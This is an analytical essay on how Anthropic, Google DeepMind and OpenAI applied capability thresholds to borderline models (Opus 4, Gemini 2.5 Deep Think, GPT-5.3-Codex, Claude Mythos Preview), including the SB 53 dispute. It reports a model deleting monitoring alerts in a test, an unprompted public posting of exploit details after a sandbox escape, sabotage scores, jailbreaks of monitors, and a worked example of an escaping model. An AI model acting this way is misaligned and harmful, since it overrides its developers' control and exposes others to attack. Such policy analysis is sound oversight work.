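Anthropic's policy did not specify a laboratory result that would justify lowering the safeguards. The laboratory trial could be read as reassuring because the top of its plausible range, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial, and laboratory work is closer to the threat than a written plan. But the two trials measured success differently, and participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. By February 2026, Anthropic had released the more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

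The doubt ended for Anthropic's later models because they became more capable. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the threshold for help with known weapons as "likely crossed". That did not show whether Opus 4 had crossed it a year earlier.

The ASL-3 label became less informative when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under it as well, because outsiders could not tell from the label whether the company had become more worried since Opus 4. The label also did not guarantee that the safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover those chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

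### From levels to arguments

In February 2026, after nine months in the "zone of ambiguity" over biological risk, Anthropic stopped using fixed levels for future models and relied instead on the arguments in its Risk Reports, but it kept the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintain or improve those safeguards for models that can help amateurs with known chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

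The case for the change is strongest at ASL-4 and above, where treating an uncertain case as if the model had crossed the threshold might have required a halt to development or protections that no company could build alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report the company's argument that the prospect of such requirements gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. That prospect also gives a company a strong incentive to find its evidence reassuring. Anthropic may be more willing to admit doubt if doing so no longer triggers these requirements.

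Critics objected most to Anthropic dropping its promise not to train or deploy models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and they doubt that the public or governments would respond the same way to a report admitting high risk. Yet they had never thought a pause likely, and a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain promises it won't keep.

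They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic partly addressed the second concern in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. METR, which had access to unpublished material, has already reviewed the first report's section on automated research (METR, 2026).

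Outside reviewers can find weak arguments, but Anthropic still decides what to do about them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in its August 2026 report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic did disclose the gap in its classifiers in that report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though under the old system the label would have stayed at ASL-3.

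Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent of the rule about doubt that decided the Opus 4 case. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that because these abilities are hard to measure, developers are biased towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. Its example is Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged could help with known weapons but did not meet the separate threshold for new ones. Anthropic still applied safeguards for both kinds of weapon. It had been similarly cautious with Opus 4, but this time no such rule required it to be.

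## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: warning levels set below the threshold

Ten weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind had a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that tests several ideas at once before it answers. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached a warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level.

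Google created the warning level, which it calls an alert threshold, to give itself time to prepare before a model became dangerous. In the same assessment, Google found that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and was unsure whether it had also reached the critical level.

### What an alert requires

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it promised to test models often enough to get a warning before one reached a Critical Capability Level. In the current version, it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than those levels. Test scores, expert opinion or other information can trigger an alert, so an alert may not depend on a single number.

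Google expects most of its response plans after alerts to focus on safeguards, though a plan may just move the alert. It promises a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable, only for a model that has reached the critical level.

The Tracked Capability Levels that Google added in April 2026 are lower than the critical ones, but they do a different job from alerts.

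| | What it indicates | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may soon reach a critical level | An assessment of how close it is, and a response plan |
| Tracked level | A model could contribute to significant but not severe harm | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before outside release |
| Critical level | A model could contribute to severe harm | The same judgement, supported by a safety case |

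A model reaches the CBRN tracked level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe" harm. A model that made small attacks much easier but large ones no easier could reach this level while remaining far from the critical level. Google also tests how close models are to tracked levels, but it sets alert thresholds only for critical levels.

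A model reaches the other tracked level if it can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" it significantly undermining human control. An inconclusive result is therefore enough to place a model at this level. In August 2025, almost the same sentence defined a critical level.

If Google had had a CBRN tracked level, Deep Think might have fit there, because it could help with parts of an attack. Doubt about severe harm would have remained, because a tracked level is for models that pose a smaller danger, not for models with weaker evidence of a large one.

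### The evidence on Deep Think

Google ran a full assessment because Deep Think was very different from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. A model reaches the relevant critical level if it can give someone with few resources significant help with scientific procedures, substantially increasing that person's ability to cause mass casualties.

Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google DeepMind reported. Like other quick tests, these could help rule out the ability but not confirm it. Specialists also marked longer written answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They found Deep Think's answers often more detailed than earlier models' and sometimes more accurate, but the model did not consistently complete every difficult step.

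The most important evidence came from 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, who examined what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage. They then estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They gave varying estimates of the chance of success without AI, but thought Deep Think helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. Google named this exercise and the model's general capabilities as its main reasons for declaring the alert.

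These were estimates by experts, and nobody had measured what novices could do with the model. In interim results, independent testers found occasional errors in its advice that took expert knowledge to spot. A novice might follow such advice and fail. Google concluded that "further study is required" to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, and gave no completion date for that study.

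Google published neither the experts' numerical estimates nor the level that triggers the alert. It withheld its threat models to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but a summary of the estimates would probably not have helped an attacker much. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Deep Think barely reached the alert level or far exceeded it.

Deep Think had also set off an alert in cybersecurity, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier. There, Google did conclude that the model was below the critical level. In one set of hacking challenges, Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy ones and all 13 medium ones, but only 3 of 13 hard ones. In a second set, designed around the skills that real attacks need, it solved 4 of 12 hard challenges.

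Google could be more confident in its cybersecurity assessment because it had difficult tests that resembled the real task, and Deep Think failed most of them. Breaking into a practice server is much closer to a real cyberattack than answering questions is to making a weapon. But the hard test sets were small, and Google acknowledged that the first one could not rule out the model significantly helping human attackers in phases of an attack that the set didn't cover.

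### Safeguards without a finding

Google took what it called "a precautionary approach" and released Deep Think with extra safeguards against CBRN misuse. Some of these blocked dangerous answers in real time, and usage limits made it harder to extract information piece by piece. Google reasoned that making a weapon would take a long time and many conversations, which would give it repeated chances to notice the attempt.

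A slower system reviewed past use. Software flagged suspicious conversations, and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examined them and could have accounts disabled. Other specialists tried to get around the safeguards so Google could improve them. Before launch, Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case based on these measures.

Google didn't need to strengthen the protection of the model's weights, because its existing security matched what its framework required for a model at the critical level. Anthropic, by contrast, had needed to tighten its security for Opus 4.

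The framework then in force required Google to test how close its models were to critical levels and then apply mitigations, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Google did both and also prepared a safety case, which its current framework would require only after Google found that the model had reached the critical level.

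Google already had the safeguards, security and safety case that such a finding would require, so completing the study would have changed little about the release. The uncertainty was therefore less dangerous, but Google also had less reason to resolve it.

### Later Gemini models

Google has since redefined the critical level that it could not rule out for Deep Think. The 2025 definition concerned actors with few resources and a "mass casualty event". The current one covers actors with low to medium resources and "additional expected harm at severe scale". A later model's rating is therefore not directly comparable with Google's August 2025 assessment of Deep Think.

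Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses CBRN risk separately against the critical and tracked levels. It also considers whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them, either of which could make a dangerous model look safe.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document from February 2026, reports that this later model also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. An alert that several models have set off still gives Google reason to be careful, but it no longer shows which of them is closest to the critical level.

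### How large a buffer should be

The safety buffer between an alert level and a critical level has to cover any improvement in models before the next test, random error in the score, and any ability the testers failed to bring out.

Suppose a developer believes a model would be dangerous if it scored 80% on a test of 200 questions. Its models have recently improved by up to three points a month, and it tests them every three months, so it allows nine points for progress between tests. With 200 questions, a score around 60% has less than a 5% chance of being more than six points too low, so it allows six points for random error. Users of its last model achieved scores five points higher than its own testers had, so it allows five points for ability the testers miss. The buffer is therefore 20 points, and the alert should go off at 60%.

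The developer can shrink the buffer by improving its tests. Monthly tests would reduce the allowance for progress to three points, and four times as many questions would halve the allowance for chance, also to three. The alert could then be set at 69%. Neither change would help with missed ability, because a larger test given in the same way misses the same abilities. To find them, testers have to make more effort to draw out what the model can do, giving it better tools and more computing time.

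Google's definition of an alert threshold mentions only one of these allowances, the one for progress before the next assessment. Google tries to reduce how much ability its tests miss by giving models suitable tools and computing time. Its framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer, but Google can test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small.

The time between full assessments also varies. Google performs one before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another assessment only if it has improved enough to undermine the case that its risk is acceptable. Releases can be close together. In the month after the Argon report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of another Gemini 4 model.

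Averages are a poor guide when models improve in jumps. In the example, a model that scored 58% would not set off the alert, but a successor that gained 25 points would pass both the alert and the dangerous score before anyone had tested it. Similarly, when Google learned from its assessment that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert, it could no longer rule out the critical level.

The example also assumes that a score of 80% on a test corresponds to a dangerous ability. Nobody had established such a score for CBRN weapons, and Google relied mainly on expert judgement for Deep Think, so it could not calculate how much of the buffer was left.

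### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic had tried to fix the size of a buffer in advance, at a sixfold margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. Tests were supposed to give warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

Anthropic also planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase. A model that came just short of setting off the warning would then have about two-thirds of the dangerous amount at its next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 to cover mistakes in the tests and any ability they had missed.

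To design such a test, Anthropic needed to know how much effective compute a dangerous model would require, before anyone had built one. It also needed to know what a model with a sixth of that compute could do. Some abilities improve steadily as models grow, while others are barely present at first and then improve quickly, so a low score on today's model may be a poor guide to what the next one can do.

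In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, so the sixfold figure had made the policy look more precise than it was.

### A second line

Adding an alert, like adding any threshold, creates another point where a model can be a borderline case. How much this matters depends on what the developer has to do when a model reaches the alert.

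After an alert, Google has to assess how close the model is to a critical level. If the evidence is too weak to show whether the model has reached that level, it may also be too weak to show how close it is. Google's own staff make this judgement, with help from outside experts if Google thinks it needs them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

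A stricter rule would require safeguards as soon as a model reached the alert. Developers could still argue about whether a model had reached it, but they would no longer have to determine how far the model was from the critical level before protecting the public. However, a large buffer would put safeguards on many harmless models and block some legitimate scientific work. A developer could reduce these problems by starting with measures that rarely affect ordinary users, such as reviewing suspicious conversations, and adding stricter filters as models get closer to the critical level.

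Google applied safeguards to Deep Think before determining whether it had reached the critical level, as this stricter rule would have required. Under its current framework, Google could still respond to the next alert by moving the alert threshold if it judged the risk acceptable and the model far from the critical level.

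## GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over a combination of abilities

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

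Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting a safeguard that its framework lists for High models, and thereby breaking a California law that had taken effect in January. OpenAI replied that the safeguard was only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

### The test results

OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter to real attackers. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It chose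 a test for each skill and set a threshold score. Passing all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| OpenAI: exploiting real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: attacks on simulated networks (Cyber Range) | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
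| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: long scenarios with several stages | Not reported | None solved |

The model improved most clearly on the simulated networks. In one scenario, it worked out unaided that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and broke into the server. Earlier models had needed hints to do this. But the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI conceded that the networks lacked the defences of a hardened target.

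OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the High threshold because it wasn't consistent enough. The company's test for consistency is CVE-Bench, on which GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex scored three percentage points apart. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that gap is about three successes out of 102 attempts. If this test decided the classification, the two models may have landed on opposite sides of the threshold by luck.

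The results from Irregular, an outside security lab, are also mixed. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had not treated as High, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories of challenge, scoring 100%, 80% and 53%. But Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Given this evidence, treating the model as High was the cautious choice. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary otherwise critical of the release, praises OpenAI for making it: "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High."

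### The clause and its two readings

The Preparedness Framework describes each threshold in a table, with one column for the ability, one for the risk that comes with it and one for the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI lists two risks. Attackers could use the model to automate and multiply their attacks. And "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. (A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a model can reach.)

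The safeguards column has four items. Three require OpenAI to secure the model, guard against misuse before releasing it, and contribute to better cyberdefence. The disputed item requires safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" that meet OpenAI's High standard. Misalignment here means the model acting against its developer's intentions, and internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff.

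In the system card, OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

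The clause's literal wording supports the Midas Project. The words about autonomy appear in the risk column but not in the safeguards column. OpenAI attached other conditions to the safeguards, such as "large-scale", so it could have added this one.

OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose better. The column contains "risk-specific" guidelines, and staff are instructed elsewhere in the framework to identify the ways a harm could happen and then choose safeguards for each. If a model needs long-range autonomy to cause the second harm, a model without it does not need a safeguard against that harm.

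But the appendix that the clause cites already covers models that lack autonomy. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". To make that claim, OpenAI would need tests showing that the model cannot act alone in the way the threat model describes, and it would put the evidence in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. Cybersecurity is the only domain whose entry for High calls for safeguards against misalignment, so if models without autonomy were exempt from the start, OpenAI would have little reason to offer the claim. I think the Midas Project's reading is therefore better, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

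The two readings differ on who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI's reading requires nothing further of the company until someone finds autonomy, while the Midas Project's requires it to show that autonomy is absent or that other protections are adequate. That would have been difficult in February, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the use had occurred, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

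### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause a serious threat such as a cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

OpenAI named only one proxy for long-range autonomy, TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* gives the model's score as 77.3%, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI did not publish a threshold above which a score would count as a sign of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that even the previous model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

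Several findings in OpenAI's own system card also give reason to doubt its confidence. OpenAI thought the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, and it found that the model rarely acted covertly without being told to. But it warned that such gains weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument was of that kind.

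In one simulated attack, the model triggered alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This shows some of the skill that makes the framework's second risk possible, but it is not evidence of bad intentions, because the model's task was to evade the defences.

The definitions of the two abilities also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, which would involve carrying out a long series of actions without direction. The overlap is only partial, because a campaign that causes severe harm might last longer or require tricking people as well as attacking computers. Still, it is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure whether the model had the first ability but confident that it lacked the second.

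OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also could not properly measure the model's autonomy, but in that case it assumed that the model lacked the ability. The same commentary argues that OpenAI should have been cautious about both. The framework treats autonomy only as a research topic and sets no High level for it, so OpenAI had no threshold to apply.

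### Whether precaution brings the whole tier

The framework requires safeguards when OpenAI finds that a model has crossed the High threshold. It has no rule for a model that OpenAI treats as High without such a finding, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI announced in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which it called "a necessary precaution". It did not argue that everything it did was voluntary, though that argument would have left it free to choose among the safeguards.

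The safeguards OpenAI did apply were mostly against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran a two-stage monitor on conversations, and required identity checks for people who often used the model's riskier hacking functions. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it expected to detect people who got through and to fix such weaknesses quickly.

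There is a case for applying only some of a tier's safeguards as a precaution, because a company might hesitate to treat a doubtful model as High if doing so brought every duty at once, including those for dangers it considered remote. But outsiders would then learn little from the label. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that OpenAI announced the associated safeguards in the system card's introduction and acknowledged only on page 29 that it might appear to have fallen short. Anthropic's 2025 rule, by contrast, gave a company in doubt no choice but to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

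### Why the wording mattered in law

California's SB 53 made this argument about drafting a legal one by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they write. Fortune (2026) reports that the law's rules on frameworks cover AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these developers must be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

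The state's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law's good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework might be excused for what it said about its compliance, but not for failing to comply.

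California's legislators had considered the combination at issue. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to a State Assembly analysis. But developers don't have to publish their risk assessments for models in internal use. They send summaries to a state office, which keeps them confidential, so the public may never see the evidence on a safeguard that concerns internal use.

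Critics doubt that the penalties matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* argues that avoiding a fine of a few million dollars would not justify delaying a release by even a day. It also points out that the law punishes OpenAI for making a strong commitment and being honest about not meeting it. Companies can respond by promising less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework for legal purposes just before the law took effect.

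The older framework still contains the disputed clause unchanged, but the cybersecurity tiers in the separate legal framework that OpenAI published in May include no specific safeguard against misalignment. If OpenAI omitted the same safeguard for a new model, it would be harder to argue that the company had broken the law.

No public ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had followed by November 2026. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new allegation that The Midas Project made in September. The group accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year, because the company had not assigned the risk tiers promised in its May document to any of its major releases since. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

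The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack that its models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), critics had cited the attack as proof of long-range autonomy. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

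### When danger depends on two abilities

Suppose a developer runs a model called Rowan on its own network, and Rowan sometimes tries to break out of its sandbox. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working if Rowan's hacking skill is weak and a 2% chance if it is strong. Rowan makes 10 attempts before losing track of what it was doing if its autonomy is low, and 300 if its autonomy is high. If the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per attempt and *n* is the number of attempts.

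| | Little autonomy (10 attempts) | Much autonomy (300 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak hacking skill (0.1%)** | 1% | 26% |
| **Strong hacking skill (2%)** | 18% | More than 99% |

Either ability alone makes an escape possible but unlikely, while both together make it almost certain. A monitor would bring the last figure back down to 18% if it reliably stopped Rowan after ten attempts, but not if it reviewed the logs the next day. This distinction matters because OpenAI's monitoring took place after the event.

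A developer that assesses each domain separately can easily attach safeguards to a whole row or column of this table, but it needs an extra rule to single out one cell. The Midas Project reads OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment as applying to the whole bottom row. This covers the most dangerous cell but also requires some unnecessary work on skilled models with little autonomy. OpenAI reads them as applying only to the bottom right cell. That means less work on safeguards, but the company has to measure both abilities and decide what to do when it can't.

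Neither reading covers a highly autonomous model whose hacking skill is just below the threshold. If Rowan had a 0.5% chance of escaping on each attempt, its developer might reasonably rate its skill below High, yet it would have a 78% chance of escaping at least once in 300 attempts.

Doubt about both abilities makes the decision harder. Say the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that Rowan is a strong hacker and a 30% chance that it has much autonomy. If the two were unrelated, the chance that it had both would be 18%. But both abilities tend to grow as models improve, so the chance could be as high as 30%. Separate tests can't show how the abilities work together, so the developer would need to test both at once, for example with a long exercise in which Rowan has to get past monitors without help.

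OpenAI could have prevented the February dispute with one more rule: when a danger depends on two abilities, assume that the model has each of them until tests rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex would then have needed the safeguards against misalignment, as would every other model with High hacking ability until OpenAI had a reliable test for autonomy. OpenAI would have had a good reason to build that test, because a model shown to lack autonomy could do without the extra safeguards, whereas on OpenAI's own reading a better test can only add to the company's duties.

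## Claude Mythos Preview: a dangerous ability that had no tier

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to the public. Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for help with cyberattacks, and the company wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision to limit access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

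Anthropic had plenty of evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking skill but no threshold to compare it with. This was different from the cases of Opus 4 and Deep Think, where developers couldn't tell whether the models had reached an existing threshold. Mythos Preview was more like Alder, the imaginary model whose skill at persuasion fitted no tier.

### What the model could do

Anthropic's older hacking tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 competition puzzles that Anthropic used from the Cybench set, in all ten attempts at each. CyberGym is closer to real work, because a model has to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a general description. Mythos Preview succeeded at 83% of the tasks on its first try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model.

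The difference was much larger when the models had to turn a flaw into a working attack, or exploit. Opus 4.6 had done this only twice in several hundred attempts with flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic then built a formal test from 50 types of Firefox crash. Mythos Preview produced exploits very reliably, though almost all of them used the same two bugs. After Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. But the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an exploit that worked there would not necessarily work against an ordinary user.

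The strongest evidence came from software in everyday use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine.

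Outside testers found some limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defences. It failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These results set only a lower bound on its ability, because it was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Even so, Mythos Preview might have been another borderline case under a threshold that required successful attacks on well-defended targets.

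### Who received access

Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its terms limited them to cybersecurity work, such as scanning their own and open-source code for flaws or testing their systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

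Anthropic monitored three kinds of use. The first, such as writing a computer worm, is almost never innocent. The second, such as developing exploits, has some good uses but could do great harm. The third, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is usually legitimate. Anthropic blocked none of them, because defenders may need to do the same things as attackers, so its main safeguard was its choice of users. For models on general release, it planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

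Anthropic also warned its partners about the model's own behaviour. During a test, an earlier version followed an instruction to break out of a sandbox and contact a researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several public websites. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause damage that is hard to reverse.

### What the policy left out

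Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. This assessment gave Anthropic no reason to withhold the model.

Hacking skill matters under the policy if the AI itself might misuse it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, considers whether a model that a company relies on might insert and exploit security flaws. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview's misalignment risk as very low, but higher than that of its predecessors. The policy has no equivalent threshold for a model that helps a person attack someone else's computers.

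The omission partly reflects how Anthropic defines a catastrophe. Its policy focuses mainly on "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document Anthropic maintains for legal purposes, also covers disasters as small as those in California's law. A large cyberattack could easily meet that lower threshold without threatening global systems.

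That explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the danger. When it admitted more partners in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, with consequences for global security. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still left cyberattacks out of its main threat models. thezvi called this odd but acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

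### How Anthropic had treated hacking before

Anthropic had anticipated the problem. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the policy, notes that this version already listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability that needed significant investigation. By May 2025, Anthropic had defined this as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Its examples included finding new chains of exploits, developing complex malware and running large, hard-to-detect network intrusions.

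Anthropic set no threshold because it didn't yet know where one should be or what safeguards to require. It also thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary by the time models had the ability, perhaps because defenders could use it too. In the meantime, it promised to consult experts, test its models and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". It intended to decide on thresholds in a future version of the policy.

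Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was chaining together new exploits, and Anthropic restricted access to it, as it had said it might. But the passage was no longer in the policy, because Anthropic had dropped the cyber entry in a rewrite on 24 February 2026 without replacing it with a threshold. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview that same day. No later version of the policy has added a cyber threshold.

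The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that such thresholds are challenging both to set and to test. But OpenAI and Google had already set some, and the report notes that every member of the forum has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

Anthropic's legal compliance framework dates from December 2025. According to Anthropic, it covers "cyber offense" and has a tiered system for assessing models. Anthropic describes its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law, but the compliance framework covers cyberattacks more fully.

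The compliance framework fills part of the gap, because California requires Anthropic to follow it. But the system card's cybersecurity chapter doesn't assign Mythos Preview to a tier or cite the framework as a reason for restricting access. The footnote rules out only the voluntary policy as the reason for the decision. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company had a legal duty to restrict the model or could have sold it to anyone.

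### Whether judgement was enough

The restriction was easy to defend. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that general release would have given attackers new exploits for almost all the world's software. The essay compares the decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic had already seen its model find software flaws.

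Some people would conclude that a company needs good judgement more than a complete list of thresholds, since no list can anticipate every danger. Anthropic's policy leaves room for such judgement. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic clarified in the policy that it might consider pausing development or deployment even when its commitments did not require it.

Discretion also let Anthropic design a restriction that suited the danger. If it had applied its safeguards for biology, which block dangerous answers, it would have stopped many people from using the model to repair software. Anthropic may also have found it easier to be open about the danger, because announcing it triggered none of the burdensome requirements that Williams and Freund discuss. However, announcing that a new model can outdo all but the best human hackers is also good publicity, so this one case is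 weak evidence that companies are more candid without thresholds.

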